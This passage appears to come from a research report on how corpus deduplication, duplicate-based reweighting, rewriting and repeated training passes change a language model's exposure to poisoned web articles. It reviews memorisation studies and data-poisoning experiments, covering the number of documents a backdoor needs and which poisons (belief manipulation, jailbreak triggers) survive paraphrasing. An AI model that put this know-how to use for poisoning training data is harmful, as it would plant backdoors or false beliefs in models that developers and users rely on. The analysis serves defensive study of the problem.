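To find out why, the researchers took one snapshot from late 2013 and compared the text that global deduplication had kept with the text it had removed. The kept text came to 31 billion tokens and the removed text to 460 billion, or 171 billion after they deduplicated it on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better than the one trained on the kept text. When the researchers read samples, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the kept text.

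The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online, so the crawler captures them many times. Global deduplication keeps only one copy of each and removes the one in the old snapshot. A page of meaningless keywords may match nothing else and stay, so junk makes up a larger share of what remains.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of duplicate documents, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried adding lighter kinds of global deduplication, by web address or by repeated lines, but all of them lowered the scores.

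However, the test was too short to show how much harm repetition can do. The team considered an extreme case in which 100 snapshots of 200 billion tokens each are identical. A model trained on 350 billion tokens from them would see each document 1.75 times on average, while a model trained on all of them would see each one 100 times. The benchmarks also did not measure memorisation or susceptibility to poisoned text.

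### Other ways of dividing a corpus

Several developers take a middle course and deduplicate only within parts of a corpus, so copies in different parts can remain. *Krutrim LLM* (2024), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes deduplicating one or two years of snapshots at a time, because a search across all 93 would have removed too much data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes splitting web text into mathematics, code, science and technology, other English text, and other languages, and searching for near-duplicates only within each category. Two copies of an article will usually fall into the same category, but a mirror with different site text could land in another.

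Multilingual corpora often deduplicate each language separately. *CulturaX* (2023), which covers 167 languages, applied MinHash and then URL matching within each language, but only for languages with more than 100,000 documents. It skipped both steps for the smallest languages, where one government's articles can make up much of the text.

Deduplicating a corpus in separate parts can leave many copies in. *DataComp-LM* deduplicated its own reconstruction of RefinedWeb in 16 parts, and a later search across the whole reconstruction removed 45% of its documents. The same kind of search found nothing more to remove from the official release of RefinedWeb.

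*Nemotron-CC* (2024), a report on a web corpus from Nvidia, estimates how much of two widely used corpora would remain after global deduplication. The larger edition of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, would shrink from 5.4 trillion tokens to 1.1 trillion, and DataComp-LM's own corpus would shrink from 3.8 trillion to 1.0 trillion. One pass through either corpus therefore trains the model on each text four or five times on average.

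### State media in FineWeb and FineWeb2

The clearest measurement for news comes from the state media articles that Li, Haider and colleagues collected from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2. The collection reflects what a model would train on, so it includes every version that the two corpora contain. The researchers also counted each web address only once:

| Part | Articles in the corpus | Distinct addresses | Ratio |
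|---|---|---|---|
| English (FineWeb) | 79 million | 21 million | 3.8 |
| Other languages (FineWeb2) | 39 million | 37 million | 1.05 |

These ratios measure how often the crawler captured the same address, not how often one site copied another. A reprint has its own address, so it counts among the 21 million. State media are not unusual in this respect, since the same ratio for FineWeb as a whole is about 3.5, measured in tokens.

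The two parts differ because the developers deduplicated FineWeb within each snapshot but FineWeb2 across snapshots. Li, Haider and colleagues describe both corpora as deduplicated within snapshots, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report in *FineWeb2* that they ran MinHash on each language across all their snapshots. An English article that the crawler captured four times could therefore stay in FineWeb four times, while a Turkish one would normally stay in FineWeb2 once.

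In a sample of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical, and the other 41% differed only slightly, in headers, footers or layout. A global search for exact copies would have caught the identical ones, and MinHash would probably have caught most of the others.

The choice of deduplication scope changes the number of exposures to a poisoned article on an English news site by an average factor of almost four, even before anyone copies the article. The factor depends on the article's age, since one from 2013 has had far more chances to be captured than one from last month.

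### Showing a document more often because it had copies

The FineWeb result suggested that repeating good documents can help a model. *LLM360 K2* concludes that developers should use duplicate counts deliberately. Its developers had already done so in their corpus TxT360. They removed duplicates globally, then weighted each remaining document by its number of duplicates, reasoning that people repost articles they think well of. A document with 2 to 5 duplicates appears 3 times, one with up to 100 appears 5 times, one with up to 1,000 appears 8 times, and one with more than 1,000 appears 10 times.

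The FineWeb2 team raises two objections to these weights. A small corpus has smaller groups of duplicates, so weights chosen for English don't suit a language with little text. The weights also favour the most duplicated documents, which the team found were generally lower in quality.

FineWeb2 instead uses its quality filters to set the weights. For each size of duplicate group, the team measured the share of documents the filters removed. In French, this removal rate was above average for documents with no duplicates and for the most duplicated ones, and lower for those in between. Most other languages showed the same pattern. The group size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, any size with an above-average rate gets a weight of 1, and the rest fall in between. This reweighting, which the developers call rehydration, generally improved benchmark scores in their nine test languages,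 including some where deduplication alone had made little difference.

Developers have continued to use the idea. *Fine PT-PT Web* stores a weight with each document that rises with its number of duplicates, but caps the weight for very large groups of duplicates, which are usually spam or boilerplate. Anyone training on the corpus can choose whether to apply the weights. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* counts how many existing datasets contain a near-duplicate of each document, and treats a higher count as a sign of quality. An article on many sites has more chances to get into each of those datasets, so copying could raise this count too.

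Such weights let copies affect training even after deduplication has removed them, but they also limit how much syndication can multiply an article. Suppose the crawler captures an article four times at its original address. Under TxT360's weights, the model trains on it 3 times. If four other sites also carry it and the crawler captures each page four times, the group has 20 documents and the model trains on the article 5 times, about 1.7 times as often. Even thousands of copies could raise the count to no more than 10, about 3.3 times the original, as long as the program puts them all in one group. Copies that it fails to match form groups of their own, each with its own weight.

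The main weakness of a duplicate count is that it does not show who made the copies. An article that fifty editors chose to reprint can have the same count as one that a single operator posted on fifty sites. The quality filters do not test for truth, so they will not separate the two either.

### Quality scores and repeated passes

The *Olmo 3* team agreed that a high duplicate count is a weak sign of quality, but chose not to use it. It removed as many duplicates as it could, then repeated documents according to their scores from a quality classifier. In an experiment that drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% worked better than using the best quarter of the pool once. The team determined by experiment that a document should appear at most seven times, and cited earlier work in which the benefit of repetition fell quickly after a handful of appearances.

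The number of showings also depends on a page's topic. The team sorted web pages into 24 topics and gave each its own schedule, based on tests of which mixtures improved benchmark scores. The chosen mixture strongly favours science, mathematics, technology and software, so a poisoned programming tutorial would probably get more showings than an equally well-written article about an election.

Of the 9.67 billion web documents that survived deduplication in the Olmo 3 pool, only 3.15 billion contributed any text to the final mix. The mix contains 4.51 trillion tokens of web text from a pool of 8.14 trillion, so each token in the pool appears 0.55 times on average. If the chosen documents are of average length, each appears about 1.7 times. Code appears much more often, about three times on average.

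Reflection, the company behind Beam, published comparable figures in November 2026. Its model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones:

| Kind of text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average showings |
|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 1.51 |
| Web in other languages | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.6 | 2.32 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 2.11 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.77 |

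The developers repeated data partly to make the training run long enough and partly to show the model valuable text again. For English web text, they ranked documents by quality, kept the best 45% by volume, and showed the top of that range about twice. This schedule used computing power roughly 10% more efficiently than showing all the kept text equally often. If the discarded 55% is included, the text was shown about 0.7 times on average, which is close to the Olmo 3 figure.

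Beam's limit is about two showings and Olmo 3's is seven, so a high-scoring article could be shown more than three times as often to Olmo 3 as to Beam. This difference affects the exposure multiplier only if the article's copies have different quality scores, for example because a copy on a cleaner page scores higher than the original.

### Rewriting web text before training

Developers of large models can run out of good web text, and repeating the same documents helps less each time. Many therefore have a language model rephrase documents. Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion tokens of such synthetic text alongside 4.4 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text. In its smaller high-quality edition, nearly half of the 1.1 trillion tokens are synthetic questions and answers based on web pages.

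Nvidia had previously rephrased only the best web text, but for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) it also rephrased the next quality level down, applying five prompts to text from 110 snapshots. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. A poisoned article at that level could appear in the corpus as the original and five rewritten copies, which deduplication based on wording would rarely match.

The company also translated web pages from other languages into English, kept those that its quality classifiers scored well, and applied four of the prompts to the best of them. A foreign-language copy that an English-only filter would have discarded can return to the English corpus this way. After training had begun, the developers found that the classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, such as advertisements and everyday conversations.

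Developers disagree about which rewrites are useful. The Olmo 3 team tested Nvidia's synthetic text and kept only the questions and answers, because the other four kinds gave worse results than ordinary web text.

Rewriting can also move a source into a later stage of training, where it makes up a much larger share of the text. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix includes 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, or 0.04% of the total. The next stage uses 100 billion tokens, and 3 billion of them are reading-comprehension questions that a language model generated from Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia's share is therefore about 75 times higher in that stage, and Olmo 3 trains on more Wikipedia-derived text there than in the main stage.

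### Which poison survives rewriting

Graf and colleagues tested four kinds of poison on documents that had already passed the quality filters. They split each document into paragraphs of at most 225 words, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked whether the poison was still there.

| Poison | What they looked for | Documents | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief manipulation | The claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
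| Jailbreak, which makes a model answer harmful requests | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Instruction extraction, which makes a model repeat its instructions | Word-for-word repetition after the trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish | The trigger and garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |

Paraphrasing is supposed to keep the meaning and change the wording, so it preserves claims but removes most exact strings. For example, the harmful answer survived in 70.0% of the jailbreak documents, but without its trigger it no longer trains the model to behave differently when the trigger appears.

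Rewriting therefore offers little protection against belief manipulation, and can increase its weight. If a developer keeps the original and adds five rewrites, each with the same 65.3% chance of preserving the claim, the corpus will contain an average of 4.3 versions of it. Backdoors that depend on exact strings gain almost nothing from the rewrites, but the original poisoned document is still in the corpus, so they would lose their effect only if the developer trained on the rewrites alone.

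The 65.3% comes from one model and one prompt, and the claims were short passages inserted into pages about other things. A paraphrase would probably keep an article's main claim more often. Prompting for a summary or a list of facts instead might keep more or fewer claims.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

Most of these numbers come from open corpora, because the companies with the strongest models publish very little about how they select and repeat their data. Penedo and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper on FineWeb that developers often keep these choices secret. Even for Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, they found that the training data was neither public nor well documented. Graf and colleagues add that major laboratories' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in what they visit and how often.

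The Beam report is unusually detailed for a commercial model, but outsiders still could not use it to trace a particular article, because some of the web data came from unnamed suppliers and the company used its own text extraction program and quality classifier. In published recipes, a document that survives deduplication appears in training between zero and ten times, before any rewriting. An analyst has no good reason to assume a narrower range for a closed model.

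## What each further copy teaches the model

A model may still train on the same document ten times after deduplication, and reworded or translated versions can add to that number. A tenth identical copy may help the model memorize the wording without helping it learn the content, while a translation may help it learn the content without reinforcing the original wording.

Most experiments measure memorisation, meaning how well a model recalls or recognises particular wording, which matters most for attacks that depend on an exact string. Fewer measure whether the model can use a fact from the text when asked about it in a new way, which matters most for belief manipulation.

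### Early findings on exact copies

In 2022, teams led by Nicholas Carlini and Nikhil Kandpal found that models memorise a text more strongly when the training data contain more copies of it. Carlini's team gave a model the opening of a training text and checked whether it continued with the original words. According to Shilov and colleagues' summary of this work, memorisation depended mainly on the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the opening.

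The number of copies of a text is still one of the best predictors of whether a model will memorise it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tests which properties of a text predict memorisation during fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model. On WildChat, a heavily duplicated dataset, counts of exact and near-duplicates scored 0.96 at predicting what a 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, scored 0.79.

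Repetition can also harm the model as a whole. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), by Hernandez and colleagues, found that models pretrained with repeated data did worse than models trained without it. Small models became worse at simple copying, such as predicting a surname that appeared earlier in the same paragraph. The damage was significant when repeated text made up more than about 3% of the corpus, far more than one widely copied article would.

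### The Hubble models

With ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it occurred often or because it is easy to learn. *Hubble* (2025), by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, separates these causes by randomizing which texts are inserted and how many times.

The main experiment has eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the inserted texts. These texts include book passages, invented biographies, conversations and exam questions, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. To keep the counts accurate, the team removed 7,540 documents from the original corpus that overlapped with the inserted texts.

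One test compares the model's loss on texts it trained on with its loss on similar texts that the team left out. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen training text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen omitted one. A score of 0.5 means that the loss reveals nothing, and 1 means that it separates the two groups completely. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens had these scores:

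| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of multiplying the number of copies by a given factor depends on how many there were to begin with. Quadrupling the copies of a book passage from 1 to 4 raises the score by only 0.02, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by 0.26. Going from 64 to 256 changes almost nothing because the score is already near its maximum.

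Each further copy may have about the same effect on the model's loss, and the apparent threshold between 4 and 64 copies may come mostly from how the score works. If the losses of seen and unseen passages follow normal curves of equal width, the book scores put the centres of the two curves 0.20 standard deviations apart after 4 copies, 0.88 after 16 and 3.75 after 64. That is between 0.05 and 0.06 per copy throughout, so under this assumption adding up exposures is a fair approximation in this range. For biographies, the effect is about twice as large, at 0.14 per copy after 4 copies and 0.11 after 16.

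What the model writes can change suddenly even when the loss changes steadily. Wei and colleagues found that they could detect memorisation from the loss even when there were too few copies of a passage for the model to reproduce it word for word. The early copies of a poisoned text may therefore have no visible effect on the model's ordinary answers, even though they bring the model closer to showing one.

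### The size of the model and the corpus

The 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at every number of copies, and their memorisation was measurable with fewer copies. After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens recalled personal details nearly perfectly when the prompt included enough of the surrounding text. A single copy of a question raised accuracy on some tests.

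The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts less well on nearly every test than those trained on 100 billion, although both training sets contained the texts the same number of times. One likely reason is that a larger corpus puts more unrelated text between copies, so the model has more time to forget.

Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how common a text is relative to corpus size. Their comparison shows that extra text weakens the effect of a fixed number of copies. But they did not test exactly whether a corpus five times as large would need five times as many copies, and backdoor experiments suggest that the number needed hardly changes with corpus size.

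The numbers in the table therefore do not apply directly to current models. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens is 40 times the size of Hubble's larger one, which should raise the number of copies needed. But the most capable models have far more than 8 billion parameters, which should lower it.

### When the copies appear in training

The Hubble team also trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts included during only one half or one quarter of training. When the texts were included only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they were included only in the last quarter, the model memorised them more than one trained on them throughout.

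Versions of the models saved during training show that memorisation of texts inserted 256 times rose while the model was still training on them, peaked once it had trained on them all, and then declined as the model forgot them. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

Developers normally shuffle a web corpus, so the copies of an article are spread through training and some come late. Counting exposures could underestimate an article's effect if developers also put the article, or questions generated from it, into a later training stage, as Olmo 3's developers did with Wikipedia.

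### Copies with some of the words changed

To measure how much slightly altered copies contribute, Shilov and colleagues generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted each passage ten times into its own public-domain book. One of the ten copies was the original passage. In each of the other nine, they replaced a fixed number of tokens with plausible alternatives, choosing different positions each time. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books in a single pass.

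They tested how well the model recognised the original passage. Their detection score has the same scale as Hubble's, but they divided the model's loss by that of another model, Llama 2, to allow for passages that any model would find easy. The scores were:

| What the model trained on | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
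| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One exact copy only | 0.59 |

Altered copies may be less effective than the small drop from 0.90 to 0.87 suggests. Each extra copy raises the score less as the score approaches 1, so a small drop can be equivalent to removing several copies.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, deal with this by converting each score into a number of exact copies. They trained models on one exact copy, two exact copies and so on, then found the number ν that gave the same score as the altered set. With n copies in the set, one of them the original, the value of each altered copy is

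(ν − 1) / (n − 1)

In one run with 10 tokens changed, the ten copies had the same effect as 6.36 exact ones, so each altered copy was worth 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60. These are the averages over five runs for GPT-Neo, another model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Tokens changed, out of 100 | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
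| 75 | 0.08 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.8 therefore applies to copies with about 5% of their tokens changed. The values were similar for the other models tested, from Google, Microsoft and Meta. They also changed little when the researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how much the model adjusts to each text, even though overall memorisation varied a great deal.

Inserting tokens into a passage reduced a copy's value less than reordering it did. A copy was worth 0.83 with one random token inserted after every 20 original ones, and 0.70 with ten. Reversing the order of 10% of the token pairs reduced the value to about 0.53. Cutting tokens from the beginning or end preserved more value than removing the same number from throughout the passage. A reprint that loses its last paragraphs or has an advertisement in the middle should therefore keep most of its effect on the passages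 that remain.

These values refer to changes within a passage, not differences between whole web pages. A mirror that replaces the menus and footer leaves every passage of the article intact, so it should contribute almost as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

Altered copies may affect a model's output less than its ability to recognise a passage. In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues gave models the first half of each passage and measured how closely their continuation matched the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.11 after one exact copy and 0.34 after ten. It scored 0.20 after ten copies when nine of them had 10 tokens changed, which is about two-fifths of the way from 0.11 to 0.34. The researchers describe the two tests as giving similar results, but this one suggests a lower value than 0.65.

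A model can learn a passage by combining different versions of it, which Shilov and colleagues call mosaic memory. They note that someone could use this to make a model memorise biased opinions or misinformation. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* argues that searching the training data for long sequences of matching words is a poor way to decide what a model could reproduce.

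Altered copies can also have a larger combined effect than exact ones because there are more of them. In a deduplicated corpus, passages with about 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 4,000 altered copies as well, each with at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy.

### Paraphrases and memory for wording

Paraphrases contribute much less to memory of the original wording. When language models paraphrased the 100-token passages, the value of each copy depended on which model did the work:

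| Model that wrote the paraphrase | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 |

Of the paraphrases, GPT-4o's taught the model the most because they kept more of the original wording. On average, they shared about 29 four-token sequences with the original, compared with about 8 for Llama 3's. A passage with 20 of its 100 tokens replaced at random taught the model as much as a GPT-4o paraphrase, even though the replacements would badly damage the passage's meaning.

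Preserving the meaning helped only slightly when Shilov and colleagues held the number of changes constant. With 10 tokens replaced, a copy was worth 0.65 if the new words fitted the context and 0.54 if they were random. They conclude that memorisation depends mainly on shared wording, but caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

The test measured how well the model recognised the original passage. A model that had learned every fact in the passage but predicted different wording would score poorly, so this result does not show that paraphrases teach little.

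### Translations and the meaning of a text

A translation shares so little wording with the original that any effect they both have on a model must come mostly from their meaning. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this shared effect in the gradients of language models. A gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its loss on a text, and training repeatedly makes such changes. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either one changes the model in a similar way.

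The researchers took 1,000 English web documents and translated them into Chinese, French and German. Across a range of models, they measured the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and the gradients of its translations. As a baseline, they did the same for pairs of unrelated English documents.

In weaker models, a translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English page's gradient was. The language of the text mattered more than its content. In more capable models, translations' gradients were consistently closer to the original's than those of unrelated pages. This gap grew during training and appeared after fewer steps in larger models.

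Model size could explain why these results differ from those on paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues used models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, and at that size memory for shared wording may dominate. If more capable models respond more to meaning, rewrites and translations could affect them more than they affected the models in those experiments.

Kazdan and colleagues summarise the shared effect with a fraction, ρ (rho). They treat each document's gradient as the sum of a part common to all documents, a part due to its meaning and a part due to its wording. After the common part is removed, ρ is the share of the remaining gradient's squared size that comes from meaning. It is close to 0 if the model treats translations of a document as unrelated and close to 1 if it treats them as the same document. Under the paper's assumptions, ρ also roughly equals the average cosine similarity between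 two versions of the same text.

The paper uses ρ to estimate how much independent information a corpus contains. If training draws n documents from a pool of K equally common meanings, the effective number of documents is

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1) / K)

For example, a million documents that express 100,000 different meanings are worth about 500,000 independent documents if ρ is 0.1, but only about 167,000 if ρ is 0.5. Adding more versions can't raise the effective number above K / ρ, which is 200,000 in the second case. The same corpus therefore contains less independent information for a more capable model.

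Larger corpora probably contain more of these semantic duplicates too. In samples of up to 100 million documents from an educational web corpus, each document's closest neighbour became more similar as the sample grew, and beyond about ten million documents the similarity rose faster than the trend in smaller samples. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began with about a tenth as many documents.

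The experiments do not show what happens when a model trains on translations. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on exact repeats instead. Having fewer unique documents did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew with model size. The researchers call exact repetition a pessimistic stand-in for semantic duplication. The formula also assumes that all meanings are equally common and that differences in wording have unrelated effects, but in real corpora a few texts have enormous numbers of copies.

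### Wasteful repetition can still strengthen a claim

Developers care about repetition mainly because it wastes computing power and can make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), two small models trained repeatedly on the same 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Their loss on other Korean text fell for about five passes and then rose steeply, gaining 2.7–2.8 nats (a unit of loss) by the 32nd pass. The models were overfitting, meaning they fitted the repeated text so closely that they became worse at predicting other text.

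The same process may help an attacker. Copies that add no new information probably still reinforce the claim they share, because their gradients point in similar directions and their effects add up. None of these experiments tested this directly for a false claim. Hubble supports the inference for memorisation, because its models learned heavily repeated texts much better than texts they had seen once.

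The Hubble results also suggest that developers would not notice the repetition from a model's general test scores. The inserted texts together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and the models performed as well on general tests as those trained without them. A 1,000-token article repeated 256 times would account for only 0.00005% of the larger corpus, so a model could retain the article without any measurable loss of general ability.

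Similar reasoning gives a rough value for translations. At a given moment in training, an exact copy pushes the model in the same direction as the original. If a translation's gradient is equally large and has a cosine similarity of ρ to the original's, it pushes the model ρ times as far in that direction. So ρ could serve as a first estimate of vᵢ, a copy's value relative to an exact duplicate. This estimate is inferred from the paper and is not one of its results.

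The estimate could easily be too low for belief manipulation, because much of a German translation's gradient comes from German vocabulary and grammar, which lowers the similarity without weakening the claim. It could also be too high if a model learns a claim in German but does not use it when answering in English.

### Whether paraphrases teach facts better than repetition

The Hubble project directly compared paraphrases with exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. GPT-4.1 mini reworded each biography for every insertion, so a biography that had appeared 64 times in identical form now appeared in 64 wordings. A program checked that each version kept all the facts.

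The better method depended on how the researchers asked for the facts:

- When the prompt contained the whole biography except one fact and offered a choice of answers, exact copies worked better. The 8-billion-parameter model was right every time after exact copies and 89% of the time after paraphrases.
- When the prompt contained only the person's name, paraphrases worked better in the 8-billion-parameter model, at least for biographies with many copies.
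- The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce the facts in its own words, although it did better when it had answers to choose from.

A prompt with nearly the whole biography resembles the training text, so memory of the exact wording helps. People who ask a chatbot about a company or a war rarely quote the planted article, so their prompts are closer to those with only a name. The name-only result is therefore more relevant to belief manipulation. It suggests that in a capable model, a reworded copy can be worth more than an exact one, which would make vᵢ greater than 1.

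Exact repetition can also tie what a model learns to one format. The team inserted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, in multiple-choice form. When the team tested the models on the same questions as sentences to complete, extra copies lowered accuracy. Varied wording might prevent this, because the model can't rely on a single sequence of words. In the Korean experiment, replacing random tokens in the repeated text cut the smaller model's eventual rise in loss from 2.8 nats to 1.6, which suggests variation limits overfitting.

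Paraphrasing does not always help. The Hubble team also paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Both models then did no better than guessing on the original questions, even though exact copies had raised accuracy sharply. Every version of the biographies stated each fact outright, whereas an exam answer depends on the details of the question, which may make it harder to learn as a fact.

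Claims that a text only implies may also be hard to learn. The Hubble models were trained on conversations by people with assigned personalities, but the training text never described those personalities. When given a username and asked to pick the matching personality from ten, the models scored close to chance. They did better when given a personality and asked to pick the username. The best model was right 34% of the time when the conversation had appeared 64 times in the training data.

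Other work on rewritten training data gives weaker evidence. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) reports gains of about 2% on tests of specialised knowledge when 1.3-billion-parameter models also trained on web text rewritten as questions and answers. But the models may have improved partly because they got used to the test format. Researchers also use synthetic text to help a model absorb a small collection of documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) expanded 1.3 million tokens of articles into 455 million tokens of synthetic text to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

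To get a value of vᵢ from the Hubble results, researchers would have to find how many exact copies produce the same accuracy as a given number of paraphrases, as Shilov and colleagues did for recognition of wording. An accuracy of 89% instead of 100% does not mean that each paraphrase was worth 0.89 of an exact copy, for the same reason that vᵢ could not be read directly from a detection score of 0.87 instead of 0.90. The Hubble models and training data are public, so this comparison should be possible without training new models.

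If an attack needs the model to reproduce particular wording, the best estimate for now of a rewritten copy's value is the measured range of 0.13 to 0.34. If the rewriting removes a backdoor's trigger, the best estimate is 0. If the aim is to make a large model repeat a claim, a reasonable range is about 0.3 to somewhat above 1. The lower end allows for models that still depend heavily on wording, and the upper end reflects the Hubble result for prompts that contain only a name.

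## How much poisoned text changes a model

A model can train on a poisoned text many times without any change in its behavior. How the effect grows with the amount of poisoned text depends on the kind of attack. A backdoor can go from no effect to full effect when the number of poisoned documents little more than doubles, whereas a preference for one brand over another grows gradually and then levels off. Ten times as many exposures may therefore make no difference, or may determine whether an attack works.

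### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how much poisoned text a backdoor needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and ran every combination three times.

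Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400–900 tokens picked at random. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

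With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The backdoor appeared suddenly. Charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to produce gibberish after about 100–125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter models after about 150–250. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter models and by 400–500 in the two largest sizes. The number of documents required is therefore only roughly constant, and larger models may need slightly fewer.

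In the runs with half and twice the usual amount of text, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. These runs are the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the size of the model.

### Density, order and later clean training

Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

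The density of poisoned examples within each batch had a smaller effect. A model processes its training examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. When many poisoned examples fell in the same batch, it took more of them in total to poison the model, perhaps because learning depends partly on the number of separate adjustments. When every example in a batch was poisoned, it took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples, to reach a high success rate. Copies of a web article should rarely be this concentrated in a shuffled corpus.

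The timing of the poison made little difference. Four fully poisoned batches were enough whether they came about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end, as long as the learning rate stayed the same.

The number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning rate. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, reaching an 80% success rate took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one attack under one training recipe.

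Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor but did not quickly remove it. In one run, Pythia trained on five fully poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The clean text also made the backdoor more precise, as the model soon stopped reacting to some phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

Pretraining on a shuffled corpus rarely leaves a long period of clean text after the last copy of an article, but fine-tuning can. In fine-tuning tests on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, poison placed at the start had almost no effect after 100,000 clean examples.

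### Distinct documents and verbatim copies

The 250 documents shared only the trigger and the fact that gibberish followed it. No experiment in the main text or appendices used 250 verbatim copies of one document.

Copies of one poisoned page might teach a model something narrower than varied poisoned documents would. Seeing gibberish follow the trigger in 250 different contexts encourages a model to produce gibberish after the trigger anywhere. If it sees 250 copies of one page, it may instead learn to produce one particular string of nonsense after one particular opening. It might still react to the trigger in an unrelated prompt, but the experiment does not show how reliably. Results from the Hubble biographies suggest that exact copies are less effective than varied ones when the prompt does not resemble the training text.

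The effect of copying is therefore uncertain. With ten exposures per article, the attacker needs as few as 25 articles if every copy has as much effect as a new document, but still needs 250 if only the first exposure to each article counts.

The number of documents is also an imprecise measure of how much poisoned text a model sees. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one page is included in the training data could make that page longer. A long page may contain many examples of the trigger, so the number of examples may matter more than the number of documents.

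### Other backdoor experiments

In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They tested a gibberish backdoor at four poisoning rates, from 0.1% of the tokens down to 0.0001%. The attack clearly worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, and lasted through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%.

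Every model in that study trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether the effect depends on the amount of poison or on its share of the training text. They are consistent with the later 250-document result from Souly and colleagues, who used 420,000 tokens of poison. That amount falls between the dose that clearly worked in the earlier study, a million tokens, and the next lower dose, 100,000.

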